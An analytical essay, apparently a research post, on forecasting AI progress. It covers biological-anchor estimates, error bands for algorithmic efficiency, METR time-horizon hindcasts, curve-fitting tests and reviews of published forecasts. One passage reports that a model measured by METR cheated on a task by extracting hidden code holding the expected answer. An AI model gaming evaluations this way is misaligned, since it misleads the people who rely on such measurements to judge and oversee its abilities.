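| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

These dates are earlier than the model's own because the calculation leaves out the model's limits on spending, prices and algorithms. The later dates in the last column also assume a pace that developers may not be able to sustain for a decade. Even so, the dates show how much the growth rate matters. Using the measured inputs moves the date for the most heavily weighted anchor 14 years earlier. The anchors' medians differ by a factor of 10^13, but growth at the measured rate would cover that difference in only about 13 years.

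### An error band for algorithmic progress

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one experiment. For a 2020 paper on the efficiency of neural networks, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and recorded the FLOP used. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

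Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for transformative AI than for image recognition. Many researchers were competing on image recognition, whereas nobody could directly reduce the computation needed to train a model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and motor control. She acknowledged that the estimate was weak, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

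The measurement by Hernandez and Brown is a performance curve of the kind that Farmer and Lafond studied, with FLOP in place of dollars as the cost of a fixed result. Their error formula can therefore show how wide a range a forecaster should have given in 2020. Nobody published this range at the time, and what follows is a reconstruction:

1. The drift μ is log 44 / 7, or 0.54 a year, which is 1.7-fold growth.
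2. Six models are too few to estimate the volatility well. The straight line that relates volatility to drift gives a K of 0.43.
3. Over the five years to 2025, the expected gain is 2.70 in the logarithm, or 15-fold. With seven years of data, the standard deviation of the error is 0.43 × √(5 + 25/7), or 1.26. Correlated shocks raise it to 1.63.
4. Growth of 3-fold a year comes to 243-fold, or 5.49 in the logarithm. That is 2.2 standard deviations above the median, or 1.7 with correlated shocks.

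Cotra also had a longer series available from Hernandez and Brown, who reported that the time needed to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

| Series | μ | K | Distance to 3-fold a year | Chance of growth at least that fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 7 years | 0.54 | 0.43 | 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations | 1% to 4% |
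| Optimization software, 21 years | 0.64 | 0.51 | 1.4 to 1.8 standard deviations | 3% to 8% |

The chances come from a normal distribution. For the first series, a Student t distribution raises them to between 3% and 7%. With either distribution, the band would have given the actual outcome a small chance, whereas the model used a fixed rate for each anchor.

With correlated shocks, the 80% range for 2025 runs from a 2-fold to a 120-fold gain. Cotra's assumption of a 4-fold gain falls at about the 20th percentile. Assuming slower progress was defensible, but using a single number instead of a range was not.

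The effect of the omission grows with lead time. By 2050, with the same seven years of data, the standard deviation reaches a factor of about 1,400, which is larger than the gap between the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. Cotra's report concentrated on the requirement because it seemed to be the main source of uncertainty, but over 30 years algorithmic progress is about as uncertain. Including that uncertainty would have put more probability on very early and very late dates.

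The 95% band covers only the errors that arise when a forecaster extends a series and later measures the same series. Here the forecast comes from image classifiers and the outcome from language models, and a formula for random shocks does not account for choosing the wrong series. The outcome fell inside the band partly because the bands for fast-improving technologies are so wide. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the method than a hindcast on one technology would be.

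### What counts as algorithmic progress

The choice of images over language may explain less of the miss than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* cites a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also studied computer vision. They found progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, which is much faster than the rate Hernandez and Brown found in the same field. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between Cotra's assumption and the measured rate splits into three parts:

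| From | To | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (1.3×) | Hernandez and Brown, images (1.7×) | 32% |
| Hernandez and Brown, images (1.7×) | Erdil and Besiroglu, images (2.5×) | 46% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images (2.5×) | Language models (3×) | 22% |

The shares are rough because the 80% interval around the 2.5-fold estimate starts at about 1.75-fold. But they suggest that the largest part of the miss came from how researchers measured progress, rather than from Cotra's caution or the change of field.

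One cause of the difference is the performance level that researchers hold fixed. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

In chess, too, the relative contributions of hardware and algorithms depend on the level of play chosen as the target. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Paul Christiano asked what it would take to win the 1995 computer chess championship. Modern algorithms would cut the winner's compute costs about 50-fold and modern hardware well over 1,000-fold, so hardware contributed far more by that measure. But if the goal is to play as well as a program from 2015, algorithms matter much more, because the old ones hardly improve however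 much compute they use.

The threefold figure for language models has similar problems, and Crox's 2025 update lists errors in both directions. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, performs better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale, so a single multiplier can miss part of the gain. Other improvements work for one family of models and don't carry over to the next, which would overstate progress. Gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers are also hard to include in a measure of *training* efficiency. A forecaster who uses effective compute should therefore give a range for its past growth as well as its future growth.

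### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He distrusted the anchors and expected new discoveries that no steady rate of "algorithmic progress" could represent. Astral Codex Ten's review compared such discoveries to those behind the airplane, which nobody could build at any price in 1900 but people could build in 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

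He also objected on the basis of "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away. A 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report to past failures does little to undermine it. Karnofsky is right that a suspicious date doesn't reveal an error in the argument. But Armstrong and Sotala's collection showed that many forecasters have chosen similar lead times, so their agreement isn't evidence that the date is right.

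In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended giving compute the most attention in a model of progress, because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that research effort determines how fast algorithms improve, so a small workforce could still matter a great deal. The record to 2025 partly supports both, since physical compute grew somewhat faster than algorithmic efficiency, but the forecast was wrong about algorithms.

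The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs. He thought the crucial input was whether Moore's law would continue, which has mattered little so far. He also pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more serious weakness.

Anyone could change the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten tried faster algorithmic progress together with slower hardware progress, lower spending and different weights, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Because the changes pushed the median in opposite directions, the result doesn't show how much each input mattered. Measuring that requires changing one input at a time.

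Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) used the same model and reached a median of 2036. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, that an AI needs somewhat less computing than the brain instead of ten times as much, and that the lower anchors deserve more weight. Even his rate for algorithms, about 1.6-fold a year, was well below threefold. The error band supports his more lasting point, that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for computing prices and algorithms.

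Astral Codex Ten's review partly defends the forecast, arguing that progress since 2020 has come largely from compute, as Cotra assumed, and that one badly wrong input caused most of the error. The strange anchors had little effect because the high and low ones cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

The review is less convincing where it argues that METR's results rule out the anchor based on horizons of seconds. Completing an hour-long task doesn't show that a model needed hour-long feedback during training. If developers mostly trained it to predict the next word, its success would be evidence for a shorter effective horizon.

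A rebuttal to the review, posted later in 2026, disputes the defense on two points. First, when two absurd estimates cancel out, the estimates between them are no more trustworthy, because the same process produced them. Second, models that reason for longer before answering sped up progress without a matching rise in training compute, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers that change too small to count as a new paradigm.

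The measured inputs can't settle the argument about averaging, because they measure the supply of compute, while the rebuttal is about how much compute transformative AI requires. Only the lifetime anchor has been tested much. Effective compute passed that anchor's median in about 2024, and transformative AI did not follow, which counts against the lifetime anchor but not against the higher ones. If the measured growth continues, effective compute will reach the short-horizon anchor's median in about 2028.

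## Testing trend forecasts on AI's record since 2019

AI's record is short, but long enough for hindcasts up to a year ahead. Two groups have run such tests, and other forecasters have published predictions with specific dates that we can now compare with events. Neither group used Farmer and Lafond's error formula, but we can test it roughly with METR's published measurements.

### Eight curves on four measures

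Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and a measure from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

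| Curve | Formula for the measure at time t | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Reasoning models started from a new level and improve at a new speed |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or two that meet at a date the software picks | The speed changed once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Progress speeds up, but only slowly |
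| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Progress speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Progress speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | The speed grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite on the date t₀ |

METR's measure here is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, and an exponential means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

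Epoch AI tested the curves using an expanding window. For METR's measure, it first fitted each curve only to models released by January 2024 and calculated the errors on all later models. It then added one model, refitted the curves and repeated the test. It calculated the typical error for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their six-month errors.

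The results could still depend on which models were included, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, so that a month with many releases would not count for more than one with few. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

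On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 on, and the pair of separate lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If the old line doubled every seven months, extending it for a year would give a forecast that was too low by a factor of 3 to 11, even without the jump.

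WeirdML was the exception in that a single straight line predicted its results best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the pace of progress.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The three measures also share many models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

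### A winner that needed hindsight

No forecaster could have used the best-performing curve at the start of the hindcasts, because it fits a separate line to reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. The hindcasts start in January 2024 for METR's measure and in June 2024 for the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster in June 2024 also had no reason to allow for a second line, and even in early 2025 that line would have depended on a handful of models.

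Epoch AI chose the dividing line in 2026, when it was already clear which models had pulled ahead. It concedes that the division is not clean, because within the same few months developers began using both more computing power for each answer and more trial-and-error training. The hindcast is good evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

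Some of the other curves needed less hindsight. A forecaster could have chosen a quadratic in 2023, and Epoch AI found that for any single measure, several curves that speed up did about as well as the best one. But the data available in 2023 gave little reason to choose a curve that speeds up. As late as March 2025, METR's comparison still favored steady doubling.

Epoch AI also did not test the random walk with drift, the model that Farmer and Lafond tested on prices. That model forecasts from the latest measurement, so its forecasts would have included the one-off jump as soon as the first reasoning models appeared, whereas a fitted line would still have predicted a fall back towards the line. Some of the line's poor score may therefore come from the fitting method rather than the assumption of steady progress.

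The winning curve may also need a third line already. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's work at Anthropic, capabilities have lately advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, roughly the period on which the second line is based.

### Release date against training compute

AI's record can also help determine whether time or compute is the better driver. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested both on 38 language models and six benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They focused on the frontier, meaning the best score any model had reached by a given date or with a given amount of compute.

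The one-step method used an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from release date or compute. The two-step methods first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The general measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, or the first principal component, a single number that captures most of what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common.

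They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points of benchmark score:

| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
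| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave more accurate forecasts than compute in both two-step methods, but compute was slightly more accurate without an intermediate step. Release date combined with the principal component had the lowest error. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date is a useful stand-in because it reflects both better algorithms and growing compute.

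Compute predicted scores better than release date did in a different test, which covered all the models and not just those at the frontier. The error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with release date. Developers release small and large models in the same month, and compute distinguishes between them where release date can't. A forecaster doesn't need that distinction to predict when the first model will reach a threshold.

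This is weaker evidence than the hindcasts on prices. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and each included few frontier models. The study also counted only the compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Still, it gives good reason not to judge a forecast by how well it fits known data. The straight lines in the first step each accounted for more than 91% of the variation in ability, yet the errors on later models ranged from 8 points to almost 20.

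For their own forecasts, they used release date and Elo ratings, partly because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for three tests of AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, Cybench covers cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, on which human experts score 1, covers machine-learning research.

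The setup affects such scores a great deal. With a simple program around it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. In the best public setup, the same model solved 62%. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned setups:

| Test | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setup | Date for 90%, or 1 on RE-Bench (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
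| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two tests assume the best setup. With a simple setup, scores on SWE-bench Verified would not reach 90% until January 2028, almost two years later. The ranges extend further after the central date than before it, as first-passage theory predicts. The range for SWE-bench Verified starts five months before the central date and ends 18 months after it. The RE-Bench range covers almost eight years, so nearly any outcome would be consistent with it.

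A result from August 2025 allows a partial check of the forecast. In the comments on tdo's post, Aaron Staley put the best SWE-bench Verified result that month at 75%. The method implies a straight line in the log odds, and a line through the forecast's 87% for January 2026 and 90% for March 2026 gives between about 76% and 81% for late August 2025. The forecast was therefore close but predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. This is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too conservative, since it did not account for reasoning models.

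*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, did worse on this test. According to Staley, the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month.

### GPT-5 as a test of compute

For OpenAI's GPT-5, forecasting from compute and forecasting from time gave opposite results. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. That is twice the estimated total for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Instead, OpenAI very likely used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

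GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although a forecaster who relied on training compute would have expected it to be weaker. Epoch AI also compared benchmark results and found dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

This happened because training methods changed. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which refines a model's behavior. The techniques behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. Competition left OpenAI little time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

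GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, including OpenAI's o3. The compute of the largest runs meanwhile grew fivefold a year, but the largest models were not always the best. We can use o3 to test the exponents that Sahal's identity gave for METR's time horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o3 arrived 25 months later:

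| Forecast for o3, starting from GPT-4 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Three times the compute, exponent 0.74 | 9 minutes |
| Three times the compute, exponent 1.44 | 19 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months | 48 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 92 minutes |

All three forecasts are too low, but the ones based on compute are much worse, even though they assume the most compute o3 could have used. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage in their hindcasts by supplying the actual later production. Here, supplying the actual later compute makes the forecast worse. A forecaster in 2023 who wrongly assumed that the best models would use five times more compute each year would have predicted ability more accurately than one who knew the actual compute.

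The exponents and the seven-month doubling time come from data that include o3's period, so the comparison isn't a true hindcast. It also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 covers only the final training run, but OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked the total would have expected further progress. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should also count.

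Epoch AI expected the old pattern to return, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. GPT-5 therefore shows that the ability a developer gets from each operation can change suddenly, not that compute has stopped mattering. A forecast that assumes a fixed compute requirement can't account for such changes.

### The error formula on METR's readings

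METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and o3 was released in April. A forecaster could then have extended that trend from o3's time horizon of 92 minutes and estimated the forecast errors with Farmer and Lafond's formula. The calculation below does this with six years of past data, for both estimates of the volatility K (0.57 from the power law and 0.92 from the straight line). It leaves out correlated shocks.

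| Model | Months after o3 | Trend forecast | METR's reading | Miss in standard deviations, K = 0.57 | Same, K = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.0 hours | 12 hours | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 10 hours | About 40 hours | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The trend predicted GPT-5 almost exactly, although GPT-5's compute did not follow the earlier pattern. Every later forecast was too low, by a factor of four by November 2026. A forecast that assumed no progress after o3 would have been too low by a factor of 26.

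With the larger K, all four readings fall within a normal range. With the smaller K, a reading as high as the one for Opus 4.6 had about a 2% chance. So AI's record fits the formula if AI progress is about as erratic as the straight line suggests for such a fast technology, and fits poorly if it is steadier.

The four rows are not independent tests, because every later reading includes the jump from the Claude models around the turn of the year. The last reading also comes from the new suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, and the figure of about a working week is Faisal's summary. On a logarithmic scale, the 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested would alone account for more than half of the final miss.

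### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent progress might have been faster. Most of a year's readings are now available to compare with the forecast.

The width of this range is close to what the error formula gives. If we start from Opus 4.5's five hours in late November and keep the same median, the formula's 20th to 80th percentile range is 14 to 42 hours with a K of 0.57 and 10 to 58 hours with a K of 0.92.

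In March, after the Opus 4.6 measurement, Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure that on tasks like METR's.

Measuring AI ability became harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results looked roughly in line with the trend. Later that month, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. For example, the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer to a task.

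If we accept the November figure of about 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Extending the latest doubling time to December 31 gives about 52 hours, which makes the two errors nearly equal (2.2 and 1.9). Cotra raised the forecast in response to a real surprise but may have raised it too far. The January forecast wasn't bad, since 40 hours was its 80th percentile and a calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at least that high one time in five.

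On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. It had not done so by early December. If it still hasn't by the end of the year, the forecast will score −0.1 on the logarithmic rule, close to the perfect score of 0, but a forecast of 2% would have scored almost the same. A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a small probability was too high or too low.

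### Eighteen months of other people's forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares a wider set of forecasts with what happened by October 2026. They were made by the public, AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

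| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
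| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI to a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. But even it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

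Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was reasonable at the time, but such a forecast will usually be too low if the fast trend continues and too high if it doesn't. His forecasts for every benchmark depended on the same uncertain choice, so they all missed in the same direction.

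The other reason was that Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases the odds by less than a quarter. Extending a line in log odds, in line with item-response theory, would have avoided this mistake.

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly about one time in four.

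The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics and programming, where Epoch AI also found an acceleration. Forecasts about the whole economy were more accurate. Most people expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. His median forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may even turn out too high.

### Which way the errors run

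The long-range hindcasts on older technologies erred slightly in the opposite direction. This hardly conflicts with the AI results, because that bias appeared only beyond 11 years, while nearly all the scored AI forecasts were for less than two years ahead. The AI results most closely resemble those for the energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues scored, where most of the errors also came from predicting progress that was too slow and probably shared a few causes.

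Some AI forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, even on benchmarks. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought there were fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. A curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, according to a comment under tdo's post, but AI reached only 3 hours the following April. Forecasts of a slowdown have not been right so far either. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's latest doubling time still implies tenfold growth a year.

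The direction of the error also depends on the measure. Extrapolations of METR's chart predict faster progress than work inside AI companies shows. For September 1, 2026, Naam converts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Part of that gap comes from the conversion. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours for the end of the year was on track. Dividing the November reading of 40 hours by GPT-5's ratio of 50% to 80% horizons gives a similar figure, about 7 hours. Naam's 26.7 hours therefore looks about four times too high, even on METR's own scale. Using 6 or 7 hours instead shrinks the gap to OpenAI's internal work from 133-fold to between 30- and 36-fold, close to the 33-fold gap Naam found when comparing the same models.

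## Revising the forecast when the trend bends

After each new result, a forecaster has to decide whether to keep the old slope. A forecaster who changes it too readily will mistake unusually good models for an acceleration, but one who waits for proof that the trend has changed may spend years publishing dates that are too late.

### A new slope, a jump or a bad reading

The error formula gives the size of miss to expect, and only about one forecast in twenty should miss by more than two standard deviations. But errors measured from a single starting date overlap, so it is better to measure each step from the previous model. The table does this for METR's readings since o3, with a forecast doubling time of seven months:

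| Step | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Miss in standard deviations, K = 0.57 | Same, K = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4× | 2.1× | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 1.3× | 2.5× | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra | 2.4× | 3.3× | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A steeper slope would make every step somewhat larger than forecast. Here one step is far larger than forecast and the next is close to it, which looks more like a jump. It could also be a measurement error, since an estimate for Opus 4.6 that was too high would exaggerate the step before it and shrink the one after.

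To test for a new slope directly, the forecaster compares the average yearly change before and after the suspected break. With m years before it and n years after, the standard error of the difference is

K × √(1/m + 1/n)

Suppose METR's doubling time really fell from seven months to four at the start of 2024, after five years of data. The drift would have risen by 0.89 a year. The table divides that rise by its standard error:

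| Years since the change | K = 0.57 | K = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The usual standard of proof is about two standard errors. A forecaster who accepts the smaller K reaches that threshold in two and a half years, while one who accepts the larger K needs 29 years.

Analysts who fit lines to the readings find stronger evidence, because they treat the scatter as temporary noise that averages out. They usually compare curves with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for each adjustable number:

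AIC = 2k − 2 log L and BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of data points and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. A broken line has two more adjustable numbers than a straight one, the date of the break and a second slope. With 15 models, it must raise log L by more than 2 to score better on AIC and by more than about 2.7 to score better on BIC.

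*I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* compares AIC scores on METR's data and finds that a broken line scores better than a straight line or a quadratic. Epoch AI used BIC to decide whether its line should break. Korenblit, a data science student who refitted METR's results with a Bayesian model, put the break in early 2024, with the slope of ability rising from 0.41 to 3.14. But the two versions of the model fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

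Tests for a break in the trend can mislead, because an analyst who tries every possible break date will find one that improves the fit even if the trend never changed. To check for this, the analyst can simulate records with a steady trend, find the best break in each, and count how often it improves the fit at least as much as the best break in the real record does.

The measure itself may also create a bend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that human times for the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. This would steepen the end of the curve. *General capability and capabilities generally* raises a similar doubt about the 2024 acceleration. The acceleration appears in both METR's measure and the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that could be because they share an error.

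### How much of the record to use

A forecaster should use every year of data if a technology's drift never changes, but if the drift does change, older years describe a process that no longer exists. Farmer and Lafond found no sign that errors grow faster with lead time than their formula allows, though they had expected that changing drifts might cause this. Longer data windows gave smaller errors. The results were similar with windows of up to 35 years, though only five technologies had records long enough to test this.

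AI may differ from other technologies because its developers replace their main training methods every few years, and because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. The record of AI progress is also so short that one change of method affects a large part of it.

The standard error above can also be used to decide when to drop the old data. On average, a forecast from the recent years alone beats one from the whole record once the true change exceeds one standard error, whatever the lead time. In the example, this happens within the first year with the smaller K and after about a year and a half with the larger K. A forecaster should therefore switch to the recent data well before a test can confirm the change. But nobody knows the true change, and an estimate from one or two years may exaggerate it.

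*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* proposes using the last year of data to forecast one year ahead and the last five years to forecast five years ahead. Hilton adds that it would be better to reduce the weight of older data gradually than to cut it off. The rule makes sense if a recent spurt is likely to be temporary, since a two-year spurt affects next year's level much more than the level in 2031. If the faster trend is permanent, the rule's long-range forecasts will underestimate progress.

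### Steady, accelerating or levelling off

Window length matters most when progress follows a single trend that sometimes changes speed. Some forecasters instead think the curve has a different shape.

Hilton defends the steady exponential. He argues that the trend has been fast since 2024 because developers began training reasoning models by trial and error with little compute, then quickly scaled that compute up. Once it makes up a large share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a steady exponential. A task twice as long gives a model feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice as much compute, and compute has grown exponentially. Hilton would put no more than about 5% on curves that extrapolate the acceleration in METR's measurements, though he expects faster-than-exponential growth eventually, once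 AI speeds up AI research.

The AI Futures Project argues that growth should accelerate even without that feedback. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes many new skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes. Someone who can already make steady progress on a year-long project needs few new skills for a much longer one. Each doubling of the time horizon should therefore be easier than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, k doublings take

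T × (1 − d^k) / (1 − d)

For any d below 1, this total never exceeds T / (1 − d), so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from 40 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Each doubling | Months to a working year | Months to 125 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes as long as the last (d = 1) | 20 | 45 | Never |
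| Is 8% shorter (d = 0.92) | 17 | 29 | 45 |
| Is 15% shorter (d = 0.85) | 14 | 21 | 24 |

The choice of d has little effect on the forecast for a nearby threshold but a large effect for a distant one. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that, in the project's own model, changing d from its default of 0.92 to 1 moves the date of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. METR (2026) accepts that the time horizon will probably accelerate at some point but notes that little data exists on how sharply.

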